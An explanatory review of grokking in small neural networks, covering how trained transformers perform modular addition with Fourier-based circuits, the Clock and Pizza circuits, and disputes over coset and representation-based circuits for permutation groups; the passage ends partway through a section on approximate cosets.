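# Grokking and the replacement of memorizing circuits by generalizing circuits

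## What is grokking, and what would it mean for one circuit to replace another?

Grokking is a sharp rise in a neural network's accuracy on unseen examples, long after the network has fitted its training examples. Researchers at OpenAI first reported it in January 2022, in small networks trained to fill in tables of arithmetic. For a long stretch of training, these networks gave correct answers only for the table entries in their training data. Then, with no change to the data or the training method, they began to answer nearly all the other entries correctly. Researchers have since worked out the calculation that a few such networks use to answer those entries. The usual account is that a mechanism for computing answers replaces a mechanism for storing them. This account combines several claims, and some of them can be true of a network while others are false.

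### How a network trains

A neural network is a long arithmetic formula with many adjustable numbers, called weights. Researchers use one set of examples, the training data, to adjust the weights, and hold back another set, the test data, to check whether the network can answer cases that weren't used to adjust them. The network gives each possible answer a score, called a logit, and a standard function turns the logits into probabilities that add up to one. The loss measures how far these probabilities are from the truth. In the experiments below, it is the negative logarithm of the probability the network gives to the correct answer. At each training step, an algorithm called the optimizer calculates which direction to move each weight to lower the loss on the training data, then moves the weight a little that way.

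Accuracy can reach 100%, but cross-entropy loss cannot reach zero, because no finite logits give the correct answer a probability of exactly one. Training therefore keeps changing the weights even after the network classifies every training example correctly. Usually the training loss then falls slowly while the test loss rises, which engineers call overfitting, and they stop the run. Many engineers also use weight decay, a penalty that shrinks every weight by a small fraction at each step. A weight then stays large only if updates from the loss keep offsetting that shrinkage.

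### The OpenAI result

Power, Burda and colleagues (2022), in *Grokking*, trained small transformers, the type of network behind today's language models, on equations of the form a ∘ b = c. The sign ∘ stood for an operation such as addition or division modulo 97, or the composition of permutations of five objects. Each number was an arbitrary symbol, so nothing in the input indicated that 5 comes after 4. The networks trained on part of an operation's table and had to fill in the rest, which the team likened to solving a Sudoku.

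Grokking was discovered by accident. According to Quanta Magazine's *How Do Machines ‘Grok’ Data?* (2024), a member of the team went on vacation and forgot to stop a training run, and the network became accurate on unseen data in the meantime. The team took the name from the novelist Robert Heinlein, who coined "grok" to mean understanding something very thoroughly.

Their best-known curves come from division modulo 97, with half of the table used as training data. Training accuracy was close to perfect in under 1,000 steps. Accuracy on the held-out half barely changed until about step 100,000 and took close to a million steps to catch up. The loss on the held-out half rose from about step 100 to about step 100,000 before falling. Anyone who had stopped training at the usual point would have concluded that the network had learned nothing general.

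For that extreme run, the team switched off weight decay to show how late generalization can begin. With weight decay on, networks needed less than half as much data to generalize as they did under most of the other training variations the team tried. The delay also depended strongly on the amount of data. For the permutation task, when training covered 25 to 30% of the table, removing one more percent of the data lengthened the median time to generalization by 40 to 50%. With plenty of data, the two accuracy curves rose more or less together. For one polynomial, x³ + xy² + y, the networks memorized the training data but never generalized within the allotted steps, even with 95% of the table to train on.

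Power and colleagues also plotted the output weights of networks that had generalized. For modular addition, the numbers formed a ring, but the researchers did not work out what calculation the ring was for.

### The standard experiment

Modular addition is ordinary addition followed by division by a fixed number p, keeping only the remainder. Clock arithmetic uses p = 12, so five hours after 8 o'clock is 1 o'clock. With p = 113, 60 + 70 gives 17, because 130 divided by 113 leaves a remainder of 17. There are only 113 × 113 = 12,769 possible pairs of inputs for p = 113, so a network can be tested on every pair it did not train on.

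Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress Measures for Grokking via Mechanistic Interpretability*, used this table in the experiment that most later work builds on. They cut the transformer down to one layer, so that they could follow a calculation from end to end. Its input is three symbols, for instance "60", "70" and "=", and it has four main parts:

- The embedding turns each symbol into a list of 128 numbers. A further list marks the symbol's position.
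- The attention layer moves information between positions. Each of its four heads calculates how much weight to put on each of the two numbers, and carries a mixture of their lists to the position of the equals sign.
- The MLP (multilayer perceptron) transforms the list at that position. It has 512 neurons, each of which computes a weighted sum and outputs zero if the sum is negative.
- The unembedding turns the result into 113 logits, one for each possible answer.

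The attention layer and the MLP add their output to the incoming list instead of overwriting it. The path that carries the old list through unchanged is called a skip connection. The whole network has a little over 200,000 weights and trains on 30% of the pairs, or about 3,830, so it has ample room to store every answer.

Training ran for 40,000 epochs, or passes through the training data. Each step used all the training data, so one epoch was one step. The optimizer was AdamW, with a learning rate of 0.001 and a weight decay of 1. Together these settings shrink each weight by 0.1% per step, so a weight that nothing else changed would lose almost two thirds of its size in 1,000 steps. In all five runs, each from a different random starting point, the model had memorized the training data by about epoch 1,400, when training accuracy was 100% and test accuracy was still low. Test accuracy climbed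 to nearly 100% at around epoch 10,000, though the timing varied somewhat between runs.

The delay depends on the amount of training data and the strength of weight decay. When Nanda and colleagues trained on 10 or 20% of the pairs, the network had not generalized by epoch 40,000. With 30 to 50% it grokked, and with 60% or more it generalized without memorizing first. Without weight decay it did not grok, although dropout, which switches off random neurons during training, worked in its place. In *Do Machine Learning Models Memorize or Generalize?*, Pearce, Ghandeharioun and colleagues (2023) trained over a thousand tiny networks on a different toy task and found that grokking again occurred only within a limited range of settings. With too little weight decay, a network only memorized, and with somewhat more, it grokked. With more still, training and test loss fell together, and with too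 much, the network learned nothing.

Weight decay cannot be the whole explanation, though, since the division run at OpenAI grokked without any. *Statistical Vignettes on the Grokking Phenomenon* (2026) also finds grokking without weight decay in a model simple enough to analyze mathematically. It attributes the delay to a combination of initial weights, signal strength, regularization (weight decay and similar constraints) and the amount of data relative to the size of the problem.

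### Circuits, and how to test for one

The word "circuit" comes from work on image-recognition networks. *Zoom In* (Olah, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020) used it for a set of features, such as curve detectors, together with the weighted connections between them. Later authors apply it more broadly. In the survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), the nodes of a circuit can also be whole attention heads or MLP layers. In each of these uses, a circuit is a part of a network's weights and activations (the values it computes for a given input) that carries out an identifiable computation.

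A generalizing circuit is a mechanism that computes the rule, so it also gets unseen pairs right. "Memorizing circuit" is a looser term for whatever in the network produces correct answers on the training examples only, which may be a distinct set of neurons or something spread across all the weights. For modular addition, researchers have described the generalizing circuit in far more detail than the memorizing one, though people often use the two terms as if they named the same kind of object.

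Researchers use ablation to find out what a network's answers depend on. They overwrite part of the computation, which may mean setting an activation to zero, to its average over many inputs, or to the value it takes on some other input. The part was necessary if performance then collapses, and it was sufficient if performance holds up when they overwrite everything else.

The trained modular addition network had a loss of 0.00000024. When Nanda and colleagues set the attention heads to zero, the loss rose to 24.3, far above the loss of about 4.7 that a network would have if it spread its probability evenly over the 113 answers. When they set the skip connection around the MLP to zero, the loss roughly quadrupled but was still tiny, and accuracy did not change. They concluded that they could leave that connection out of their explanation.

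Ablation can make an important part look unimportant if a second pathway makes up for its loss. Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) note in *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* that the choice of overwriting value can also change which circuit a researcher recovers from the same network on the same task.

### Three things "replacement" can mean

The claim that a generalizing circuit replaces a memorizing one may mean any of three things. Takeover means the network's outputs come to depend on the generalizing circuit, whether or not the memorizing one is gone. Removal means the weights that carried memorization shrink or disappear. Rebuilding means the new circuit uses different representations and steps, rather than just reusing the old parts in a new way.

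An invented network shows that a network can compute the sum of two numbers and still only memorize its training pairs. It adds modulo 7, so there are 49 possible pairs. It was trained on 20 of them, chosen to include every first number and every total from 0 to 12 (before reducing modulo 7). One group of neurons signals the total and feeds 20 lookup neurons, one for each training pair. The lookup neuron for 5 + 4 responds fully when the first number is 5 and the total is 9, adding 10 to the logit for the answer 2. If the first number is 5 but the total is different, it responds weakly and adds 3 to the same logit. The other lookup neurons work the same way. The network gets all 20 training pairs right but the other 29 wrong, because the weak responses always favor answers to other pairs with the same first number.

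Takeover can happen alone. Suppose that direct connections grow from the total neurons to the logits, so that a total of 2 or of 9 adds 30 to the logit for 2, and likewise for the other answers. All 49 pairs now come out right, and they do so because of the direct connections. The lookup neurons are still there at full strength, so there has been no removal. The total neurons have merely acquired a second use, so there has been no rebuilding either. (An ablation could miss this takeover if it used only training pairs. On those, either route alone gives the right answer, and a researcher would have to compare the sizes of the logits or turn to unseen pairs.)

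A memorizing circuit can be removed without being replaced. If we raise the weight decay in the original network far enough, the lookup neurons' weights shrink to nothing before any other mechanism has formed, and accuracy on the training pairs falls from 100% to chance, one in seven.

Rebuilding without the other two is the least obvious case. Suppose the original network keeps its lookup neurons but also grows a separate group of neurons that does not use the total neurons. The new group represents each number as an angle on a circle, adds the angles, and adds 1 to the correct logit for every pair. This is a complete and quite different mechanism for modular addition. But on the unseen pairs, the lookup neurons add 3 to an incorrect logit, which outweighs the new group's 1, so test accuracy does not change. If the lookup neurons are set to zero, the network answers all 49 pairs correctly.

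Nanda and colleagues claim that both takeover and removal happen in real modular addition networks. They say that training gradually amplifies a mechanism built on sines and cosines, and that weight decay later removes the memorizing components. Rebuilding is harder to establish because it requires comparing the new mechanism with the old one, and therefore knowing something about what the old one was made of.

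Two circuits can have different connections and still carry out the same computation. Bayat Makou and colleagues extracted 75 circuits from five language models of 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters. The task was always to copy an earlier word or word piece in a sequence, and only the frequency of these items varied. The circuits for rare and common items had visibly different connections. Yet connections from one circuit also helped with items of other frequencies, and in all but the smallest model, a core shared by most of the circuits recovered at least 99% of their performance. So showing that one circuit replaced another requires evidence about what the network represents and which steps it performs, in addition to evidence that its connections changed.

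The distinction matters for AI safety because researchers inspect models' internals in the hope of catching dangerous behavior that outward tests miss. Suppose they find the representation behind some behavior in a half-trained model and build a monitor on it. If a later gain in capability reuses that representation, the monitor has a fair chance of still working. If a new circuit takes over instead, the monitor tracks a part of the model that the outputs no longer depend on, and the researchers' earlier findings may no longer hold. Barez and colleagues say it is an open question which jumps in behavior reflect real changes in a model's internal mechanisms, and that nobody has yet shown that the quantitative findings on grokking apply directly to large-scale language model training.

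## How does a grokked network add numbers?

The network that Nanda and colleagues trained adds by rotation. It represents each number as an angle, adds the two angles, and compares the result with the angle of every possible answer. Nanda and colleagues named this procedure the Fourier multiplication algorithm, after the branch of mathematics that breaks patterns into waves. Angles suit the task because a full turn leads back to the starting point, just as adding p leads back to the same remainder.

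### The algorithm

The numbers from 0 to p − 1 can be placed at equal distances around a circle, with the number a at an angle of 2πa/p radians, where 2π is a full turn. Adding 1 then means rotating by one place. With p = 7, the numbers 9 and 2 land on the same point, so rotation gives the remainder without a separate calculation.

The numbers can also go around the circle in larger steps. At frequency k, the number a sits at the angle 2πka/p, and consecutive numbers lie k places apart. As long as p is prime and k is not a multiple of it, every number still has a point of its own, and only the order around the circle changes. For p = 113 there are 56 distinct frequencies, because k and 113 − k give the same circle in opposite directions. Below, w is short for 2πk/p. The algorithm has four steps:

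1. The embedding turns a into cos(wa) and sin(wa), the coordinates of its point on the circle, and does the same for b. It does this for a handful of frequencies. No calculation is necessary, because the embedding is a lookup table with an entry for each number, and training can store any function of a in it.
2. The attention layer and the MLP multiply the coordinates of a by those of b. Two identities from school trigonometry turn the products into the coordinates of the summed angle: cos(w(a + b)) = cos(wa) cos(wb) − sin(wa) sin(wb), and sin(w(a + b)) = sin(wa) cos(wb) + cos(wa) sin(wb).
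3. The output weights compare this point with the point for each candidate answer c, using cos(w(a + b − c)) = cos(w(a + b)) cos(wc) + sin(w(a + b)) sin(wc). For a given c, cos(wc) and sin(wc) are fixed numbers, which the network can store as weights.
4. The logit for c is the sum of these cosines over all the frequencies in use, each with its own coefficient.

(The summary of the algorithm in Nanda and colleagues' paper misprints the identity for cos(w(a + b)), with an a where the first b should be. Their later derivation has the correct form.)

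A cosine reaches its maximum of 1 when its angle is zero or a whole number of turns. For a prime p, cos(w(a + b − c)) equals 1 only if c is the correct remainder, so the correct answer always has the highest logit. Three of the steps need only lookups and weighted sums, which networks do easily, but the multiplication is difficult.

### A worked example

With p = 7, a = 3 and b = 6, the sum is 9, so the answer is 9 mod 7 = 2. At frequency k = 1, neighboring numbers are about 51.4 degrees apart on the circle. The number 3 sits at 154.3 degrees, with cosine −0.901 and sine 0.434. The number 6 sits at 308.6 degrees, with cosine 0.623 and sine −0.782.

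The cosine of the summed angle is (−0.901 × 0.623) − (0.434 × −0.782), or −0.223. The sine is (0.434 × 0.623) + (−0.901 × −0.782), or 0.975. The point with these coordinates lies at 102.9 degrees, the position of the number 2, so the network reaches the answer without computing the ordinary sum, 9, at any stage.

The table gives the score of every candidate, at single frequencies and in total.

| Candidate c | k = 1 | k = 2 | k = 1 and 2 | k = 1, 2 and 3 |
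| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | −0.22 | −0.90 | −1.12 | −0.50 |
| 1 | 0.62 | −0.22 | 0.40 | −0.50 |
| 2 (correct) | 1.00 | 1.00 | 2.00 | 3.00 |
| 3 | 0.62 | −0.22 | 0.40 | −0.50 |
| 4 | −0.22 | −0.90 | −1.12 | −0.50 |
| 5 | −0.90 | 0.62 | −0.28 | −0.50 |
| 6 | −0.90 | 0.62 | −0.28 | −0.50 |

With k = 1 alone, the correct answer scores 1 and its neighbors on the circle, 1 and 3, score 0.62. At k = 2, those neighbors are two places away and their score is negative. The candidates 5 and 6 are now closest to the correct answer, but they scored low at k = 1. Adding the scores from both frequencies gives the correct answer a total of 2 and the best rival 0.40, so the gap grows from 0.38 to 1.60. With all three frequencies that exist for p = 7, every wrong answer gets the same score.

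### Why the network needs several frequencies

At p = 113 the neighbors on the circle are much closer together. The correct answer scores 1 and the nearest wrong answers score cos(2π/113), or about 0.9985, a margin of only 0.0015. The margin is the same for every frequency the network might use, because changing the frequency only changes which wrong answers are nearest.

At frequency 14, for example, the wrong answers eight places from the correct one score 0.998. At frequency 35 they score −0.990, so the two scores nearly cancel when added, which rules those answers out. Answers 16 places away score 0.994 and 0.961 at these two frequencies, but frequency 52 gives them a negative score. The waves reinforce one another at the correct answer (constructive interference) and partly cancel elsewhere (destructive interference).

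The network that Nanda and colleagues examined in most detail uses five frequencies: 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. If each had a coefficient of 1, the correct answer would score 5 and the highest-scoring wrong answers, 16 places away, would score 2.59.

A network with a single frequency could also widen its margin by multiplying every score by a large number. To match the trained network's loss, its one wave would need a coefficient of about 10,000, whereas five equal waves would need coefficients of only about 7 each. Weight decay discourages large coefficients, and Pearce and colleagues give this as the reason networks use several frequencies.

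In *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*, McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025) calculated how many frequencies a network needs if they are random and have equal coefficients. The number needed for a reasonable margin grows only with the logarithm of the modulus. By their formula, four random frequencies at p = 113 have at least an even chance of putting the correct answer more than 0.4 ahead of every wrong one. When they trained networks on moduli of very different sizes, the number of frequencies did grow roughly logarithmically. Single-frequency solutions exist, but training found them rarely, and only at extreme settings.

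### How the network multiplies

Attention heads are well suited to multiplication because each head multiplies the lists for the two numbers by the weights it puts on them. In Nanda and colleagues' network, the weight on the first number is close to 0.5 plus a multiple of cos(wa + θ) − cos(wb + θ), where θ is a constant angle, and the two weights add up to 1. When these weights multiply lists that contain cos(wa) and cos(wb), the output includes the product cos(wa) cos(wb).

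Only two of the four heads do this, one at frequency 35 and the other at frequency 52. The weights in the other two heads both vary at frequency 42, but in opposite directions, so the variation cancels out. Together, these two heads just add more of the embeddings for all five frequencies. The researchers suspect that weight decay keeps the embeddings small and that the heads make up for it. The multiplication for frequencies 14, 41 and 42 therefore has to happen in the MLP.

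An MLP neuron can't multiply two inputs directly, but ReLU (rectified linear unit), which sets negative values to 0, makes approximate multiplication possible. Suppose x and y are each 1 or −1. A neuron that computes ReLU(x + y) outputs 2 if both are 1 and 0 otherwise. The formula ½(1 + x + y + xy), which contains the product xy, gives the same results in all four cases. For values in between, the match is only rough. If x and y are both 0, the neuron outputs 0 and the formula gives ½.

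A neuron that squared its input would multiply more cleanly, since (x + y)² contains 2xy. ReLU is similar in the way that matters here, because it equals x/2 + |x|/2, and |x|, like x², has the same value for x and −x.

He, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition*, tested how much depends on this symmetric part. They trained a network of 512 ReLU neurons on the complete table for p = 23, then replaced the ReLU with other functions without retraining. Accuracy stayed at 100% with |x| or x², but fell to about 4%, roughly chance, with x or x³, which have no symmetric part. Because the training data included every pair, this network could not grok, but its weights had the same wave structure.

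Multiplying in this way also produces terms that the algorithm does not want. Suppose a squaring neuron receives cos(wa + φ) + cos(wb + φ), where φ is an angle, the neuron's phase, that differs from neuron to neuron. Suppose also that its output weight for candidate c is cos(wc + 2φ). Its contribution to the logit for c is then

cos²(w(a − b)/2) × [cos(w(a + b − c)) + 2 cos(wc + 2φ) + cos(w(a + b + c) + 4φ)].

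The wanted term, cos(w(a + b − c)), does not contain φ, but the other two terms in the brackets do. If the neurons' phases are evenly spread around the circle, those two terms are positive for some neurons and negative for others, and they add up to zero across the neurons. He et al. compare this to a majority vote.

Pearce and colleagues gave a small network the numbers modulo 67 already arranged in a circle, and it learned to add them with perfect accuracy using only five neurons and 20 trained weights. The neurons' phases were almost evenly spaced. Pearce and colleagues also proved that five neurons with evenly spaced phases solve the problem exactly if they square their inputs, but only approximately if they use ReLU.

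The factor in front of the brackets depends on a − b, and for some pairs it is close to zero. Neurons of that frequency then contribute almost nothing, and other frequencies must determine the answer. Not every circuit for this task has such a factor, and researchers use it to tell circuits apart. Wang, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *Probability-Signature Dynamics*, showed that ReLU neurons can avoid this factor if they have separate random phases for a and b. On average, each neuron then contributes exactly 4/(3π²), or about 0.135, times cos(w(a + b − c)).

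Wang and colleagues also proved that a network built like this gives the correct answer with near certainty if it has enough neurons. The guarantee is very loose, in part because it has to cover the case where every neuron has the same frequency. At p = 113 it takes effect only at around nine billion neurons, although real networks work with 512.

In *Modular Addition Without Black-Boxes*, Yip, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) studied how trained ReLU neurons multiply, using transformers whose attention always put equal weight on both numbers. The MLP therefore had to do all the multiplying. In their main network, trained on addition modulo 59, almost every neuron had one dominant frequency, shared by its inputs and outputs, and its output phase was very nearly twice its input phase. The neurons' phases were spread roughly evenly around the circle.

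Yip and colleagues found that the sum over these neurons approximates an integral, the area under a curve. Each neuron supplies one narrow rectangle, and the exact area is ⅔ cos(w(a + b − c)), the score that the algorithm must compute. The rectangles' total area came within 3 to 5% of the exact area. The team then trained 150 more networks. In 100 of the 151, the input and output frequencies matched for every neuron. The error was below 10% for 82% of the frequencies in those networks.

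### The evidence from the trained network

Nanda and colleagues needed only a few waves to describe the network. The small number matters because a sum of enough waves can reproduce any table of numbers, so finding waves would prove little by itself. Of the 56 possible frequencies, only six have a substantial presence in the embedding, and only five of those play a significant role later in the network. Nanda and colleagues called these five, listed above, the key frequencies. The rest of the network shows similar periodic patterns. For instance, one attention head's weights rise and fall at frequency 35, and one neuron's output does so at frequency 42.

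The output weights match the algorithm closely. Nanda and colleagues multiplied the MLP's output weights by the unembedding to get a single matrix that maps the 512 neurons to the 113 logits. A matrix of this shape could combine the neurons in more than a hundred independent ways, but this one relies almost entirely on ten, a cosine and a sine for each of the five key frequencies. The remainder has less than 0.55% of the matrix's norm.

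They then checked what the neurons contribute along those ten directions. For the cosine at frequency 14, the largest terms were 44.6 cos(wa) cos(wb) − 43.6 sin(wa) sin(wb). The algorithm requires the two coefficients to be equal, and they nearly are. Across the ten directions, a single wave in a + b accounted for 93 to 98% of the variance in the neurons' contribution.

The logits fit the formula in step 4. A sum of five cosines with five adjustable coefficients explained 95% of the variance in the about 1.4 million logits over all pairs of inputs. When the researchers replaced the real logits with this formula, the test loss fell from 0.00000024 to 0.00000005.

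Individual neurons are less regular. The researchers fitted each one with waves of a single key frequency and products of two such waves. This explained more than 85% of the variance for 433 of the 512 neurons. These neurons fall into groups by frequency, and each group affects the logits almost entirely through waves of its own frequency. For instance, the output weights of the 44 neurons in the frequency 14 group consist almost entirely of the cosine and sine at that frequency.

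All of this shows that the numbers inside the network look as the algorithm says they should. Whether the answers depend on those numbers is a question for ablation, and Nanda and colleagues ran several:

- They replaced the outputs of the 433 neurons with the fitted formulas and left the others alone. The loss rose by 3% and accuracy did not change.
- They removed one frequency at a time from the logits. Removing any of the five key frequencies raised the loss substantially, and removing any other frequency did no harm.
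- They removed everything from the logits except the key frequencies. The loss fell by 70%.
- They kept only the ten directions in the neurons' output that the algorithm uses, and the loss halved. When they removed just those ten, it rose to 5.27, which is worse than the 4.7 of pure guessing.

The rise to 5.27 is the most convincing of these results. The 70% improvement is tiny in absolute terms, a fall in loss from 0.00000024 to 0.00000007 in a network that already got every answer right. Still, it suggests that whatever lies outside the key frequencies slightly harms the answers. Nanda and colleagues later repeated two of these ablations throughout training, and called the resulting measures restricted and excluded loss.

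The other four runs with the same settings gave similar results. Each network had three or four key frequencies, which mostly differed between runs. Removing them raised the loss to between 6.5 and 11, and removing everything else lowered it by around 70%. The team also examined networks with two layers, other primes and other amounts of training data, and concluded that every network that generalized under weight decay used some version of the algorithm. Later work has not weakened the case that such networks use these waves to add. Wang and colleagues describe the evidence from interventions as strong, and treat why training produces waves as the open question.

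### What remained unexplained

Some details of the main network did not fit this explanation. The embedding contains a sixth frequency that the later layers hardly use, and the researchers did not explain it. The single-frequency formulas did not describe the other 79 neurons well. The cosine formula leaves 5% of the variance in the logits unexplained, though the ablations indicate that the network performs no worse when this part is removed.

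The fit was much poorer in a few other networks. One that trained on 80% of the pairs got more than 99.95% of the test pairs right with only two key frequencies, but the formula explained only 64% of the variance in its logits. Networks that trained with dropout instead of weight decay had between five and nine key frequencies, and their embeddings were not limited to a few frequencies. At the lowest dropout rate, the formula explained 71 to 74% of the variance, even though accuracy was about 99.6%. Nanda and colleagues suggested, without testing either idea, that these networks had not trained for long enough and that dropout forces a network to keep spare copies of what it computes.

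The largest gap in the explanation concerned the MLP. Nanda and colleagues showed what goes into it and what comes out, but Yip and colleagues objected that this left the step in between as a black box. Their own account, in terms of areas, explains this step for networks with constant attention. It does not directly cover the network that Nanda and colleagues analyzed, where the attention heads do some of the multiplying before the MLP receives its input.

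## Do all networks that learn modular addition end up with the same circuit?

Most of the explanation in the last section comes from one network, and it applies to others only if training tends to produce the same mechanism. In 2020, Olah and colleagues proposed the universality hypothesis, which holds that similar networks trained on similar tasks form similar circuits. If the hypothesis is true, researchers can take a small network apart by hand and apply what they learn to large ones. Otherwise, they have to analyze each network from scratch, and would do better to build automated tools for that.

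Chughtai, Chan and Nanda (2023), in *A Toy Model of Universality*, distinguish two versions of the universality hypothesis. Strong universality means that similar training always produces the same features and circuits. Weak universality means that the networks share principles, but each implements them in its own, partly arbitrary way.

### The Clock and the Pizza

Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Clock and the Pizza*, trained many small transformers on addition modulo 59 and described two different circuits, the Clock and the Pizza. Both place the numbers on circles. The Clock is the Fourier multiplication algorithm, and the point it computes for the sum lies on the circle. The Pizza averages the points for the two numbers being added, which usually gives a point inside the circle.

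A clock face shows how averaging two positions can identify their sum. The pairs 2 and 4, 1 and 5, and 8 and 10 all add up to 6 on a clock, and their midpoints all lie on the straight line from 3 to 9. The first two midpoints are on the 3 side, with the midpoint of 1 and 5 closer to the center, and the third is on the 9 side. Every other sum has its own line through the center, and together the lines divide the disc into slices.

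To get from the line to the answer, the circuit doubles the angle. The direction of 3 is 90 degrees and the direction of 9 is 270 degrees. Doubling either one gives 180 degrees, ignoring full turns, and that is the position of 6. Doubling requires only absolute values, because |cos t| − |sin t| is roughly cos 2t, and two ReLU neurons can compute an absolute value between them. So the Pizza never has to multiply a coordinate of a by a coordinate of b. At one frequency, its logit for candidate c is approximately

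|cos(w(a − b)/2)| × cos(w(a + b − c)).

The Clock's logit is just the second factor. The first factor is the distance of the midpoint from the center, which is zero when two numbers are directly opposite each other on the circle. In that case, the midpoint doesn't determine the answer. On a clock face, for example, 1 and 7 have the same midpoint as 2 and 8, although the answers are 8 and 10. With a prime modulus, no two numbers are exactly opposite, but some pairs are nearly opposite.

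A Pizza network therefore relies on several circles, since numbers that are opposite on one circle are usually not opposite on another. When Zhong and colleagues kept only one circle in the embedding of a Pizza network, accuracy fell to 32.8%, with the errors concentrated at certain differences between a and b. With three circles, accuracy was 91.4%, while a Clock network with three circles got every answer right.

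The researchers used two measurements to tell the circuits apart automatically:

- Gradient symmetricity compares how a logit responds to small changes in the embedding of a and in the embedding of b. The Pizza uses only the sum of the two embeddings, so the responses should be identical. The similarity was 99% in their example of a Pizza and 33% in their example of a Clock.
- Distance irrelevance measures how much the correct answer's logit varies among pairs with the same a − b, as a fraction of its overall variation. It is low if a − b largely determines the logit, as in a Pizza. The two examples scored 0.17 and 0.85.

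The Clock example was a standard one-layer transformer. In the Pizza example, attention always put equal weight on both numbers, so it could not multiply. Zhong and colleagues also trained networks that mixed learned attention weights with constant ones. Networks with mostly learned attention became Clocks and those with mostly constant attention became Pizzas, with a fairly sharp boundary between them. Wider networks needed a larger share of learned attention to become Clocks. The researchers' explanation is that extra width helps the linear layers more than it helps attention. Some networks may have used a Clock at some frequencies and a Pizza at others.

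Many networks fitted neither description. Only 34% of the one-layer transformers and between 6 and 12% of those with two to four layers passed a strict test for circular embeddings. In some of the others, the numbers' embeddings lay along a line or a looping three-dimensional curve. Plotting waves of different frequencies against each other can produce such curves, so these networks may use waves too, but Zhong and colleagues left them for future study.

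### Is the Clock real?

Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025), in *On the geometry and topology of representations*, argue that the Clock and Pizza circuits are nearly the same. They trained hundreds of networks on addition modulo 59 and examined the inputs to the MLP neurons. At a given frequency w, a typical neuron receives cos(wa + φ) + cos(wb + ψ), where φ and ψ are its phases for the two numbers a and b. If φ and ψ are equal in every neuron, the neurons together receive only the sum of the two points, as in a Pizza. If φ and ψ are independent, the neurons receive both points in full, which gives a torus, the surface of a doughnut. Neither case matches a Clock, in which the neurons would receive an angle sum that had already been computed.

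The phases were nearly always close to equal, whether attention was constant or learned. Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues also analyzed the trained networks that Zhong and colleagues had published. In both the supposed Clock and the Pizza, the inputs to the neurons of one frequency formed a flat disc, and two dimensions accounted for more than 99% of their variance. The team concludes that the pure Clock is possible in theory but does not arise in practice. Networks without attention that received the two embeddings side by side formed the torus instead. The disc is a flattened projection of the torus, so the team places both in one family.

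This is good evidence that attention does less of the adding than the name "Clock" suggests. Even in the network that Nanda and colleagues analyzed, the MLP did much of the multiplying. But a shared disc alone does not explain why the logits of Zhong and colleagues' two networks depended so differently on a − b. The new networks also trained on 90% of the table, and Nanda and colleagues saw no grokking in their experiments when the share was that large.

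### Permutations

A second dispute began with a broader class of tasks. A group is a set of elements with a rule for combining any two of them, in which every element has an inverse that undoes it. The numbers modulo p form a group under addition. The 120 ways of rearranging five objects form another, called S5, where combining two rearrangements means doing one after the other.

A representation of a group assigns a matrix to each element so that multiplying the matrices of two elements gives the matrix of their combination. It is irreducible if it does not break down into smaller representations. For modular addition, the matrices rotate a plane, and each frequency corresponds to one irreducible representation.

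Chughtai and colleagues proposed that networks use these matrices for every group. On their account, the embedding looks up the matrices for a and b, and the MLP multiplies them. The output weights then multiply the product by the inverse of the matrix for each candidate answer c and take the trace, the sum of the diagonal entries. The trace is largest for the correct answer. For rotations it equals 2 cos(w(a + b − c)), so the Fourier multiplication algorithm is a special case.

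In a network trained on S5, traces from only two representations accounted for 84.8% of the variance in the logits. Removing both from the logits raised the loss to 7.60, much worse than the 4.8 expected from guessing. The same pattern appeared in MLPs and transformers trained on six other groups.

In *Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets* (2023), Stander, Yu and colleagues trained networks of the same design on S5 and came to a different conclusion. They found neurons that each check one fact about the answer, such as whether the object in place 5 ends up in place 1. The first rearrangement moves that object to some place i, and the second moves whatever is in some place j to place 1, so the object from place 5 reaches place 1 only if i = j.

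In their illustration, the neuron receives −4, −2, 0, 2 or 4 from the first rearrangement, for i = 1 to 5, and 4, 2, 0, −2 or −4 from the second, for j = 1 to 5. The two inputs cancel exactly when i = j. Otherwise, the sum may be positive or negative. ReLU passes on only positive values, so another neuron with the signs reversed has to handle the negative sums. When these neurons fire, they favor the answers that do not put the object in place 1. There are 25 combinations of a starting place and a final place, and checking them all leaves only one possible answer. The rearrangements that take the object from place 5 to place 1 form a coset, so the team called this a coset circuit.

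Their interventions supported this account. When they removed every neuron that did not fit the coset pattern, accuracy stayed the same in 126 of 128 networks. When they replaced ReLU with the absolute value, which is zero only if the inputs cancel, the average loss fell from about two millionths to less than a trillionth. They found no sign that the networks multiplied matrices, except in the trivial case where each "matrix" is a single number, 1 or −1.

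The logits were consistent with both accounts. For the main representation in Chughtai and colleagues' network, the trace for a candidate answer is the number of objects that the candidate and the correct answer put in the same place, minus one. A coset circuit that counts these matches would produce the same pattern of logits.

In *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks*, Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024) concluded that both teams had found real properties of individual neurons but neither had worked out how the neurons combine. The main representation acts on a four-dimensional space, and its matrices permute five evenly spaced vectors in that space. Each neuron corresponds to a pair of these vectors, so a complete circuit needs 25 neurons. Each neuron uses a single representation, as Chughtai and colleagues observed, and its inputs are constant on cosets,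 as Stander and colleagues observed. Their account also explains why networks learn this representation more often than another of the same dimension, for which a complete circuit would need at least 100 neurons.

Wu and colleagues tested explanations by writing programs that use them to prove a minimum accuracy for a network without trying every pair of inputs. Their own explanation guaranteed at least 95% accuracy for 45 of 100 networks but guaranteed nothing for roughly half. The coset explanation alone guaranteed nothing for any of them, although they admit that their method of converting it into a proof may have been too pessimistic. They also repeated Stander and colleagues' interventions on a network that the coset explanation could not fit, and the effects were in the same direction. Those interventions are therefore only weak evidence for coset circuits, and about half of the networks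 still have no full explanation.

### One abstract algorithm

McCracken and colleagues used cosets to unify the circuits for modular addition. At modulus 66, a wave of frequency 11 repeats every six numbers, so a neuron with this frequency responds identically to 1, 7 and 13. These numbers belong to one coset because they all leave remainder 1 when divided by 6. At modulus 67, which is prime, a wave of the same frequency repeats about every 6.09 numbers, so the neuron responds almost identically to 1, 7 and 13. McCracken and colleagues call such a set an approximate coset.

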